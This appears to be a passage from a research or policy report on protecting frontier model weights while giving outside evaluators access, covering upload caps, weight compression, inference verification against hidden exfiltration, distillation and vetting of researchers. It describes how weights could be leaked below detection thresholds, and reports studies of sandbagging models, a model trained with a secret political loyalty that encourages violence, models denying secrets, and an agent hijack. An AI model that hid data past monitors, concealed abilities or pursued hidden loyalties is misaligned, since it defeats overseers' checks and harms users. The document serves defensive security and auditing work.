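If approved code hides pieces of the weights in its results, how much a thief gets depends on how much data the company lets out. The weights are enormous and most research results are small, so the company can limit the rate of outgoing data to a level that is ample for results but would make extracting the weights take years.

### The argument from size

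The weights of a frontier model can run to terabytes, whereas most secrets are small enough to send over almost any connection in a second. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) therefore proposes a data centre whose outgoing cables are physically too slow to carry the weights out in a useful time. An attacker who had taken over every computer inside still couldn't make the cables faster, so the limit would protect the weights even if vetting, software and hardware enclaves had all failed. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) puts it, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that.

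Greenblatt had commercial models in mind. As an extreme case, he imagined a 100-terabyte model that writes a short book for every person on earth. If the company could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, all eight billion books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for the post and got below one bit per token, but his results made 0.1 look unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would be about as large as the weights. Outside researchers need far less output than a commercial service does, so a limit on output suits them better.

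Greenblatt, who wrote that he was not a security expert, gave the idea about a 25 percent chance of working so well, at fairly low cost, that a thief would have to get past the building's physical security. He gave it about a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

Anthropic has since adopted a weaker version, limits on outgoing traffic that it described in May 2025. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that it would be very hard for a thief to get the weights out before being caught. Anthropic said the security measures that included these limits were meant for attackers other than states. The draft SL5 standard goes further and relies on a hardware cap on traffic leaving each Weight Enclave as the last defence.

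A cap only covers data that leaves by cable. Someone could still carry a storage device out of the building, and the timing of messages can convey information that a count of their bits would miss. A hacker could also use the model without copying it. Greenblatt discussed all three problems and suggested measuring outgoing data with several independent devices, some from entirely separate manufacturing processes, so that a state could not defeat them all with one hidden flaw.

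### How long a copy would take

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs:

time to leak = size of the weights in bits ÷ (compression factor × output rate the thief controls)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. The output rate is the total across every channel the thief controls. The table applies the formula to a 1-terabyte (8-trillion-bit) model and assumes that the thief can use all of each allowance.

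| Total output the thief controls | Time without compression | Time with tenfold compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| 200 kilobits per second | 463 days | 46 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 50 gigabytes per month (RAND's limit for an isolated SL5 network) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 1 megabyte per second (the cap in the *AI 2040 transparency plan*) | 12 days | 28 hours |

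Suppose a company gives each of twenty outside researchers an allowance of 10 kilobits per second. A thief with one allowance would need 25 years to copy out the weights, but a thief who has compromised the system that handles everyone's results controls 200 kilobits per second and could finish in 463 days, or in 46 days with tenfold compression. An OC5 operation can last several years, so neither delay is long enough. The company therefore has to cap the total and divide it among its researchers, which means each gets a smaller share if it admits more of them.

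*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that a rate limit is effective only if it covers all outgoing connections from every place that stores the weights. If the company opens a second research site with its own copy of the weights and a separate, equal limit, a thief who can reach both sites could copy the weights out in half the time. Weights could also leave on the encrypted drives that Thiergart and colleagues let a company use to move larger amounts of data between Weight Enclaves, so someone has to guard and account for those drives as carefully as the network connection.

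RAND's limits on how much data may leave protect the weights less if a thief can compress them. For SL4, RAND suggests that no more than perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size should leave in a year. At that rate, stealing the weights would take 20 years without compression but only one year with twentyfold compression. The SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month is much looser, at 60 percent of a 1-terabyte model per year, and makes sense only because several people have to approve each removal. If a thief can deceive or recruit those people, the cap alone would delay the theft by less than two years, even without compression.

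### How far a thief could shrink the weights

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits. A thief can compress them further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work straight away. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed two open Qwen2 models far beyond normal practice, then repaired some of the damage with further training. They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent. The compression factors in the table assume that each original weight takes 16 bits.

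| Model | Bits per weight | Compression factor | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at fourteenfold compression (the paper calls it sixteenfold). A leading conventional method reduced the same model to chance at that size. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01 percent as much as the original training. Random weights given the same repair also scored at chance, so the compressed file did preserve the model's knowledge. But the model's error in predicting ordinary web text still rose from 3.28 to 3.69, damage that the exam score hardly reflects.

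The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at elevenfold compression. This may be because Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller one. The paper's most alarming figure is a possible 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, but it is based only on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on full evaluations of whether the compressed model still worked. A 160-fold compression is therefore not established for frontier models, but a security team planning for SL5 can't rule out something like it.

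To estimate how compression affects theft, Brown and colleagues imagined an attack on a public service running a model about the size of GPT-4, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief controls up to 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of their output for hidden data. If each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day, their figures imply that the theft would take about 118 days without compression and less than four days with 32-fold compression. With text alone, compression cuts the time from about 16 years to about six months. If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent per day, as they assumed, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected through text alone from 0.2 percent to 83 percent.

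These estimates have two weaknesses. The paper gives no exam score for a compression factor as high as 32, and the estimates assume that the daily chance of detection doesn't depend on how active the thief is. Still, they show that a company can't judge a cap by the size of the uncompressed weights.

A cautious company could set a daily output limit based on how long it wants a theft to take. At 32-fold compression, the thief of a 1-terabyte model has to get about 31 gigabytes out. To make that take at least five years, the company can release no more than about 17 megabytes a day in total. If it plans for hundredfold compression, the limit falls to 5.5 megabytes a day. Both limits are small by the standards of modern networks, but 17 megabytes holds nearly three million words of plain text, so twenty researchers could send out all the prose and tables they were likely to write.

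The company could also try to make the weights harder to compress, but Brown and colleagues achieved only a 3 to 10 percent improvement. They had more success with a forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It survived a short round of further training, though they did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. A watermark in the copy that outsiders study would not prevent theft, but it could later show whether a stolen model came from that copy.

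### Why raw internals have to stay inside

The argument from size does not hold for a full recording of a model's activations, which can be larger than the model itself. For a large model with 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, a full recording takes up about 3.3 megabytes per token. A thousand prompts of a thousand tokens each would produce about 3.3 terabytes, more than three times the size of the 1-terabyte model in the earlier examples. Under a cap of 17 megabytes a day, the researcher could take out the activations for five tokens a day.

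If the company raised the cap to let such recordings out, the same connection could carry the weights. Inspection would be little help, because a reviewer can read a page of results but can't tell whether a terabyte of numbers contains activations or disguised weights. Charnock and colleagues warned that even genuine activations could help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model.

The analysis therefore has to run inside the enclave with the model, and only summaries can leave. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model's activations differ between tests and real use. Her code can train a simple classifier inside the enclave and send out one score per prompt. A thousand scores of four bytes each come to 4 kilobytes, about a billionth of the full recording. She can store the recording inside and analyze it again later, provided she can run new code there.

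In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests a similar arrangement for a company's own staff. Researchers who need a lot of output could work in an intermediate data centre beside the one that holds the weights, with limits on what leaves each centre. Outside researchers could work there too and examine large files without sending the files to their own institutions. However, they would have to travel to the site, and the company would have to treat the intermediate centre as part of the protected system.

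Small secrets, such as a password, an encryption key or a description of a training method, would still fit easily into 4 kilobytes. The company has to protect these with other measures, such as human review of outgoing data or the glass-box design's checks on results.

### Looking for weights hidden in ordinary answers

A cap limits how much a thief can take but doesn't reveal a theft in progress. One early proposal, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, was to look for text to which a language model assigns low probability. This would catch a server that sent the weights as long strings of numbers, but a careful thief can hide data in text that reads normally.

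Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a stronger check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A language model selects each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the seed, a second, trusted server can repeat the calculation and check whether the answer matches. If a compromised server alters its answers to carry hidden data, they won't match.

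The two servers' outputs sometimes differ even when neither server has been compromised, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently between runs. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this left the next token uncertain in about 2 percent of cases. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide data within these natural differences. For an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity remained available for hidden data, which slows a thief down by a factor of more than 200. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model through its outputs could take about a day without the check and more than 200 days with it.

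Checking answers takes less compute than generating them, because the trusted server can examine all the tokens of a finished answer at once and the company only needs to check a random sample. But the calculation assumes that the trusted server and its logs are secure, that the thief can't predict which answers the company will check, and that no information escapes in other ways, such as through timing. It also assumes that the weights can't be compressed. Tenfold compression would reduce the 200 days to 20. Rinberg and colleagues mainly aim to help companies move from SL3 to SL4, and describe their work as a basis for SL5.

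In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) used the earlier rule as an alarm that goes off at the first highly suspicious token. In simulated runs of 250 answers, the alarm went off falsely on nearly every honest server and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed. The 2025 paper had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this was one way to apply its rule.

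Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers, and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent if the traffic stays similar to the honest sample used to set it up. It caught the thief who didn't know the seed in every run on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed could make detection harder by sending less. On one 32-billion-parameter model, the method always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On another model, whose honest answers were less consistent, it missed a larger leak of 0.030 bits per token in every run.

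At a leak rate of 0.030 bits per token, leaking a 1-terabyte model would take more than 260 trillion tokens, which is more than any group of outside researchers would generate. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such checks can slow the theft of weights but cannot prevent small secrets from being stolen.

Both papers have a further limitation for research access, because they cover text that a model generates, not the results of analyses. A company could repeat a researcher's analysis on a second machine and compare the results, which would expose a compromised server that had altered them. But if the researcher's own code hid the weights in its results, the second machine would reproduce the same hidden data. The company still depends on code review and the cap to guard against a malicious researcher.

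### Imitating a model without copying it

A thief may not need the weights if he can imitate the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes the danger that an attacker could replicate a model's capabilities with a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars. It found that defences that alter or restrict the answers are generally insufficient. The company also can't tell from a single query whether it came from a customer or an imitator.

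Five thousand answers of a thousand tokens each come to about 20 megabytes of text. At 10 kilobits per second, sending them out would take less than five hours, while sending out a copy of the 1-terabyte model would take 25 years. A cap based on the size of the weights therefore hardly slows this kind of imitation.

Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through queries typically perform significantly worse than the original. The attacker also has to supply a student model and the computing power to train it. But imitating one dangerous skill may be enough for the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets that SL5 should protect, because an adversary could use them for distillation.

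In their work on compression, Rinberg and colleagues let a small model ask a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about each problem it was solving. The ten bits of answers closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. On the easier tests, most of the gain came from the small model checking its own work, since it did about as well when it answered its own questions. The stronger model was also given the correct answer before it replied. The experiment measured only help with individual problems, and nobody distilled a model from the answers, but it shows that the number of bits leaving a facility is a poor measure of how useful they are.

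Other limits work better against imitation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes an attacker by how many queries he can make, how many prompts he can use, and what the interface lets him see. The size of the weights is not a factor. A company can restrict all three more easily for evaluators than for the public. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes the modern threat as involving queries spread over many accounts, and a research programme with ten named users offers little opportunity for that.

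Of the three, the information shown by the interface is the hardest to restrict, because evaluators have good reasons to want more of it. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a model's answers are enough for distillation, but its written reasoning makes the imitation substantially more effective. The draft standard suggests removing the reasoning to reduce output. This would also hinder imitators, but evaluators would lose access to the reasoning too. They could instead read it inside the facility and take out only their conclusions.

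A detailed interface can also reveal some of the actual weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through ordinary queries for less than $20. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal state, and estimated that its last layer would cost less than $2,000 to recover. One layer is a small part of a model, so a cap meant to protect the whole file would not have delayed them much.

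*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reports that two years later, nobody had extended the attack past that layer. It attributes this to the limits of what an ordinary interface reveals, not to attackers having yet to find the right method. That is reassuring for query access, but not for white-box access, which also shows an evaluator the activations of deeper layers. A company that offers white-box access has to test which combinations of measurements reveal weights, as well as limit how much data the evaluator can take away.

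## Which research remains possible under the strictest rules

If outside researchers could run only code that the company had reviewed and signed, and could take away only a few megabytes of results a day, some kinds of research would hardly suffer, while others would become almost impossible. The effect would depend mostly on whether researchers could say in advance exactly what they wanted to measure, and less on how deeply they wanted to look into the model.

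### Seven kinds of work

The last column of the table is a rough judgement based on RAND's benchmarks and the draft SL5 standard. It assumes that the company wants to help and that its chips can run the analysis safely. Thiergart and colleagues leave the second assumption open for interpretability work.

| Kind of work | Access needed | Can she specify it in advance? | Size of the results | Fit with SL5 rules |
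| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability tests by query | Queries | Yes | Kilobytes of scores, or megabytes of full answers | Good |
| Tests without safeguards | Queries to a version without refusals or filters | Yes | The same | Good, if the prompts pass screening |
| Fine-tuning to reveal hidden capability | Retraining a copy of the model | Mostly | Kilobytes of scores | Fairly good, if the copy stays inside |
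| Reading activations | Approved analyses of internals | Yes, for a known measurement | Kilobytes of summaries, or terabytes of raw recordings | Good for summaries only |
| Gradient-based methods | Running the model backwards to compute gradients | Usually | A few prompts or scores, though raw gradients can be as large as the model | Fair |
| Training new interpretability tools | Activations from a great many prompts | Partly | Often tens of gigabytes | Poor, unless the tool stays inside |
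| Open-ended exploration | Free use of the weights | No | Unpredictable | Very poor |

Capability tests are the easiest to accommodate, because a batch of questions can wait for screening and the answers are short. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators need fewer samples for a reliable result if they can see token probabilities, which requires only slightly deeper access.

Testing a model without safeguards does not require more output to leave the facility than testing it with them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends testing versions whose abilities are not suppressed by safeguards, because a low score may otherwise only show that the safeguards worked during the test. The obstacle under SL5 is that the prompts look like attacks and some of the answers may be dangerous. The company could grade the answers inside the facility and release only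 the scores.

Fine-tuning can be run as a self-contained job. The researcher submits training examples and a test, and the company's system retrains a copy of the model, runs the test, returns the score and deletes the copy. The researcher can also list several training settings and have them reviewed together. But there is no natural stopping point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that some further improvement is always possible, so a low score after ten attempts doesn't rule out a higher one after fifty.

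Some ways of reading activations also produce very little data. The logit lens, for instance, converts the model's intermediate state into the words the model would be likely to output next if it stopped computing there, and the result can be a short list.

Gradient-based methods help find prompts that make a model misbehave. An algorithm calculates which changes to the prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, makes one, and repeats. Tlaie and Farrell add that unusual gradient patterns can reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Training also relies on gradients, so chips that support training should already have most of the operations these methods need.

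Developing new interpretability tools is harder because the tools can be very large. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network trained to break a model's activations down into features that people can interpret, such as "legal language". One with a million features, covering a single layer of 16,384 numbers, consists of two tables with 16.4 billion entries each, or about 66 gigabytes in total at two bytes per entry. Under the cap of 17 megabytes a day from the earlier example, exporting it would take more than ten years. The researcher could leave the tool inside and take out descriptions of a few hundred features, but building a good one also requires many rounds of adjustment.

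### Whether deeper access finds more

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that queries do not reveal everything important about a model. If so, a company that refuses the other kinds of access limits what researchers can learn. The paper's central argument is that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so queries can reveal a flaw but cannot rule one out.

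They illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who worries that a model treats conservatives and liberals differently can compare any number of answers and still miss the cases where it does. If she instead trains a classifier on the model's internal states, and the classifier cannot tell which kind of user the model is talking to, she has stronger evidence that the model will not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

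Casper and colleagues surveyed existing techniques, drawing many of their examples from image recognition. They acknowledged that some query-based attacks were competitive against language models. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny. Experiments since 2024 support this much more strongly for some purposes than for others.

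The clearest evidence concerns hidden capabilities. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make an open Llama model "unlearn" biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The original model scored 70 percent on a test of this knowledge. The best version from each method scored between 24 and 32 percent, about as well as guessing. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that only change the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights.

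The best prompt attack never raised the score above 39 percent. Tampering raised it to between 57 and 71 percent for seven of the eight unlearning methods, and as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the unlearning. With the eighth method, the score reached only 36 percent, but the resulting model had trouble writing fluently. An evaluator limited to queries would have concluded that most of these models had little knowledge of dangerous biology. The comparison overstates what queries alone can do, because two of the five prompt attacks used gradients to find their prompts.

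This finding matters even for a model that the company will only ever offer through an interface and that no thief or customer can retrain. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did, so it gives evaluators a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder problem, detecting models that have been trained to hide their abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify them. It had 160 person-hours to query the models and use probes, simple classifiers that check activations for signs of deception. It classified one model correctly, but missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly accused all three honest ones.

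The probes did better than queries and correctly flagged one underperforming model, but they also reacted to harmless quirks that the first team had planted, such as a habit of using double negatives. The investigators then got 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, but training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every underperforming model.

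The training also raised the scores of some honest models, so it was better at measuring what a model could do than at proving that the model had been hiding abilities. That measurement is often enough for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous. However, training on answers from a different test did not work, so the evaluator has to run a separate job for each ability of concern. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a trained-in password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons.

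Fine-tuning, the form of deep access with the best evidence behind it, fits strict rules fairly well. A company could approve one standard fine-tuning job, let the evaluator supply a few examples for each test, and release only the scores. If it refused all retraining, changing the model's activations might be a partial substitute, and the glass-box interface allows this. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing activations unlocked hidden multiple-choice ability in eleven models as well as fine-tuning did, although an earlier benchmark had found that the approach failed. The result is recent, and it covers models of up to 32 billion parameters that were deliberately trained to hide the ability.

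### Hidden motives are a different matter

The evidence is more mixed when evaluators look for hidden goals and habits rather than hidden abilities. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an open model to favour one politician. The model behaved normally unless a user held extreme views that would help the politician, in which case it encouraged the user to act on them, even violently.

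Five query techniques never detected a model's loyalty to a politician unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best technique succeeded in 17 percent of attempts. Each technique had only 30 attempts per model at each level of prior knowledge, so a larger search might have found something. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data identified examples that taught the loyalty, though less precisely as the developer mixed in more harmless data.

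Lamerton and Roger tested queries and training data, so their result supports giving auditors more information about how the company made the model, but it is not evidence for reading the model's internals. An SL5 company would be reluctant to release its training data, but it could run an approved monitor over the data and release a list of any suspicious topics it finds. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise suggests AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share. The auditor would still need some assurance that the monitor had seen all the data.

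In the largest comparison of auditing tools, those that only query a model did better than those that examine its internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs.

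The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It used a helper model to write many varied openings and had the model under study continue them as plain text, without the usual chat format. Tools that used model internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, they lowered the agent's success rate by about four percentage points, partly because noisy results sent it after false leads.

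Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, got a similar result with models that contained a secret but gave answers denying it. Examining the models' internals helped, but the best method was to write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. Ordinary customers often can't use these query techniques, so an evaluator has to ask for them specifically. The techniques involve only text, so they would fit SL5 rules well.

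Despite these results, internals may still help a good researcher. Most of the internals-based tools in *AuditBench* analysed the same 50 general prompts every time and gave the agent a filtered summary, much as a fixed library of approved analyses would. A person who could choose her own prompts and follow up on an odd result might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

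Queries are also less informative if the model recognises that someone is testing it. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that good behaviour is then no longer strong evidence of safety, and proposes checking whether a model's activations distinguish tests from real use. Our researcher wanted this measurement from her thousand prompts, and she can specify it in advance.

All of these experiments used open models with flaws that researchers had planted. A flaw that arises by accident in a frontier model may be easier or harder to find, and outsiders have had too little access to closed models to know which. On present evidence, a company at SL5 that allowed queries in every format, standard fine-tuning jobs and a few summary measurements could preserve much of the outside scrutiny that has worked so far, but it would lose more of the research that might produce better methods.

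### Why exploration suffers most

In exploratory work, each result determines the next step. Suppose the researcher finds that the model distinguishes her tests from real conversations. She will want to know which layer makes the distinction, then which words in the prompt cause it, then whether the model behaves worse when she removes the signal. If it doesn't, she may have misunderstood the signal and have to return to an earlier step. She could not have written the later scripts on the first day, because she didn't yet know what they should measure.

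If this takes 40 steps at six minutes each, she finishes in four hours on an ordinary machine. If the company needs two working days to review and sign each script, the same work takes 80 working days, or 16 weeks. Even at RAND's minimum of 24 hours per script, it takes about eight weeks. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. With two-day reviews, an evaluator who got exactly 20 days could complete ten of the 40 steps.

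The team in the underperformance game would also have suffered. Its 160 person-hours amounted to about a week's work for three or four people, enough time for about three successive steps if each took two days.

She could save time by planning for several outcomes. If each step has two possible results, a package that covers every path through the next five steps contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 analyses. Eight such packages cover all 40 steps in 16 working days, if the reviewers can still check each package in two days. But they would have to check 248 analyses instead of 40. The plan also fails as soon as she gets an unexpected result, and finding those is the main reason to explore.

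Removing the steps that don't need the protected model would help more. Much of an afternoon's work is fixing bugs and discarding bad ideas. Casper and colleagues describe a "flexible query API", which gives auditors full access to a mock model and mock data so they can develop a test before the company runs it on the real ones. If researchers could do 30 of the 40 steps on the mock model, the remaining ten would fit into 20 working days.

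The company could also review an AI agent like the one in *AuditBench* once, instead of approving each step of an investigation, then give it a fixed set of safe tools and let it investigate inside the facility. Its ten written guesses would fit under any output limit. But the agent could only combine tools that someone had already built, and even with the best tools in *AuditBench*, the agent missed the hidden behaviour in 42 percent of runs. The company would also have to guard against the agent, since the draft standard treats a misaligned AI model as a possible insider.

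### What the substitutes leave out

A fixed library of approved tools is the simplest substitute for direct access. The company reviews each tool once, and any number of researchers can use it without further delay. Researchers can use the library to check for known warning signs, but not to find a problem that nobody thought to build a tool for. Sheshadri and colleagues needed several rounds of refinement on a separate set of practice models before their tools for reading internals gave usable results. A library that works on one model may need similar refinement for the next.

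The company also knows which tools are in the library. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw. A developer could also train against known measurements of the model's internals. Outsiders therefore need a way to add tools that the company has not yet trained against.

If the company's own staff run the outsider's code, this only partly reduces the delay, because the draft's ban on interactive coding in Weight Enclaves applies to employees too. An employee could look at the raw recordings and suggest what to try next, but an outsider who suspects the company of hiding something can't rely on those suggestions.

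She could make these judgements herself as an embedded evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that working inside a developer makes assessments deeper and more flexible, and notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to live internal systems. At SL5 she would still have to wait for signatures, but she could examine large files on site. The company's own interpretability researchers would face the same wait, so the company would have a good reason to speed up reviews for everyone.

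Older versions of the model let a researcher watch how a behaviour develops during training, but they cannot show what later training added. Lamerton and Roger gave their models the secret loyalty after the main training was complete, so an auditor who received only the earlier version would have found nothing wrong. Charnock and colleagues similarly note that a model evaluated through early access may change considerably before its release. A recent version is also nearly as valuable to a thief as the final one. A model from a previous generation would be safer to share, but it would reveal less about the current one.

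Open-weight models offer the most freedom, because researchers can explore them without review. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that they were about four months behind the best closed models. They are good enough for developing many methods, as the experiments in this section show. Some results also carry over to closed models. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 reused prompts that had been developed by applying gradient methods to an open model.

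But two models with similar scores on capability tests don't necessarily have the same flaws. In *AuditBench*, tools that worked on some models failed on others trained from the same base model by a different method. A closed model from another company will usually differ much more. Open models may also lag further behind the models that SL5 is meant to protect, because the lag is measured against models the public knows about. If Nardo is right that the best internal models are three to six months ahead of the publicly known ones, open models would trail the best internal models by about seven to ten months. Researchers could use that time to prepare their methods, but they would still need to run them on the protected model to learn whether it has a particular flaw.

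## Whether outside researchers can be vetted and stay independent

Some of the measures that reassure a company about an outside researcher make her less credible to everyone else. Before letting her work on site, the company has to trust her about as much as its own staff. But the public has to believe that she would still report bad news about a company that screened her, watches her work and can revoke her access.

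### The draft standard's five levels

Thiergart and colleagues want a company to assign every position one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), depending on how close the position brings someone to the protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. Everyone, at every level, would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire that the US government gives to applicants for sensitive posts. Each higher level would add requirements to those of the level below.

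| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the person agrees to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the person and with references | Also to follow the two-person rule and give notice of travel |
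| SenL-5 | Also intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring turns up a warning sign. Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and even someone at SenL-4 needs a SenL-5 holder as an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

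A private company can only consult sources that the law opens to private employers, so it can't check an applicant's answers against intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say that companies may need the government's help to counter threats from nation-states, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. The limits of private vetting are one reason they insist on two people for operations on the weights. They are also unsure whether privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, would permit the monitoring they want.

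These doubts also apply to employees, but a company may have watched an employee work for years, while it might meet an evaluator a few weeks before her project starts. This difference matters because, as the invented example of ten outsiders showed, the total risk depends more on how well a company vets outsiders than on how many it admits.

### Three people who might ask to come in

The hardest case is a foreign academic with funding for a three-month interpretability project. An American company may be unable to check records in her home country, and Thiergart and colleagues do not settle what would count as equivalent screening for non-US citizens. From SenL-3 upwards she would have to report her foreign contacts, who probably include most of her family and colleagues. If the vetting took two months, she would need to apply long before her funding began. The company could give her provisional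 access in the meantime, but only with extra controls.

She would almost certainly work under escort. Escorting her for 40 hours a week over 13 weeks would take 520 hours of a custodian's time, or 1,040 if the company decided that a visitor doesn't count as one of the two authorised people. She probably couldn't get a US government clearance, because RAND says applicants need an American agency to sponsor them and official duties that require classified information. The government could also stop her work at short notice, just as it ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. For most visitors like her, staying outside and submitting analyses for the company to run would be more practical.

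A staff member of an evaluation organisation is easier to vet, because she may return for years and the company can spread the cost over many projects. But her employer serves several developers. METR, for example, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its pilot risk assessments. The limits on second jobs might stop her from working with two of them at once, and the restrictions after SenL-5 might keep her from moving to another developer's evaluation later. AI companies already worry about evaluators working for more than one developer. People involved in talks with the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one from working at another simultaneously, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

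An organisation could assign a separate team to each developer. With five developers and teams of six, it would need 30 people, which is a lot for a small nonprofit, and nobody comparing the companies could see all the evidence. The host company would also have to find escorts. If it had 20 custodians and each visitor needed one, a team of six would occupy 30 percent of them. The draft sets no ratio, so one custodian could perhaps watch several people in the same room. Clearing the evaluators to SenL-5 would remove the need for escorts, but Thiergart and colleagues reserve that level for custodians, who approve operations on the weights, and auditors shouldn't have to approve the operations they are auditing.

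A government evaluator with a security clearance has passed an investigation that no company could carry out. But under the draft, the company's own SenL-5 clearance takes the place of government clearances, so she would need an escort unless the company agreed to recognise her government clearance. A British evaluator from UK AISI might hold a high clearance at home and still count as a foreign national in California.

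Government institutes have already worked with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute that later became CAISI access to major new models before and after release (FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team at first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent and succeeded in about half of its attempts. An attacker could have used this method to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites.

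This is good evidence that a government team can find what a company has missed, though the team was testing a product's security and did not need the weights. The agreements are also voluntary. Government evaluators don't depend on the company for their salaries, but they answer to a government that may want to use the model or avoid embarrassing a national champion. Much of what they find could stay classified.

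### What evaluators need to keep private

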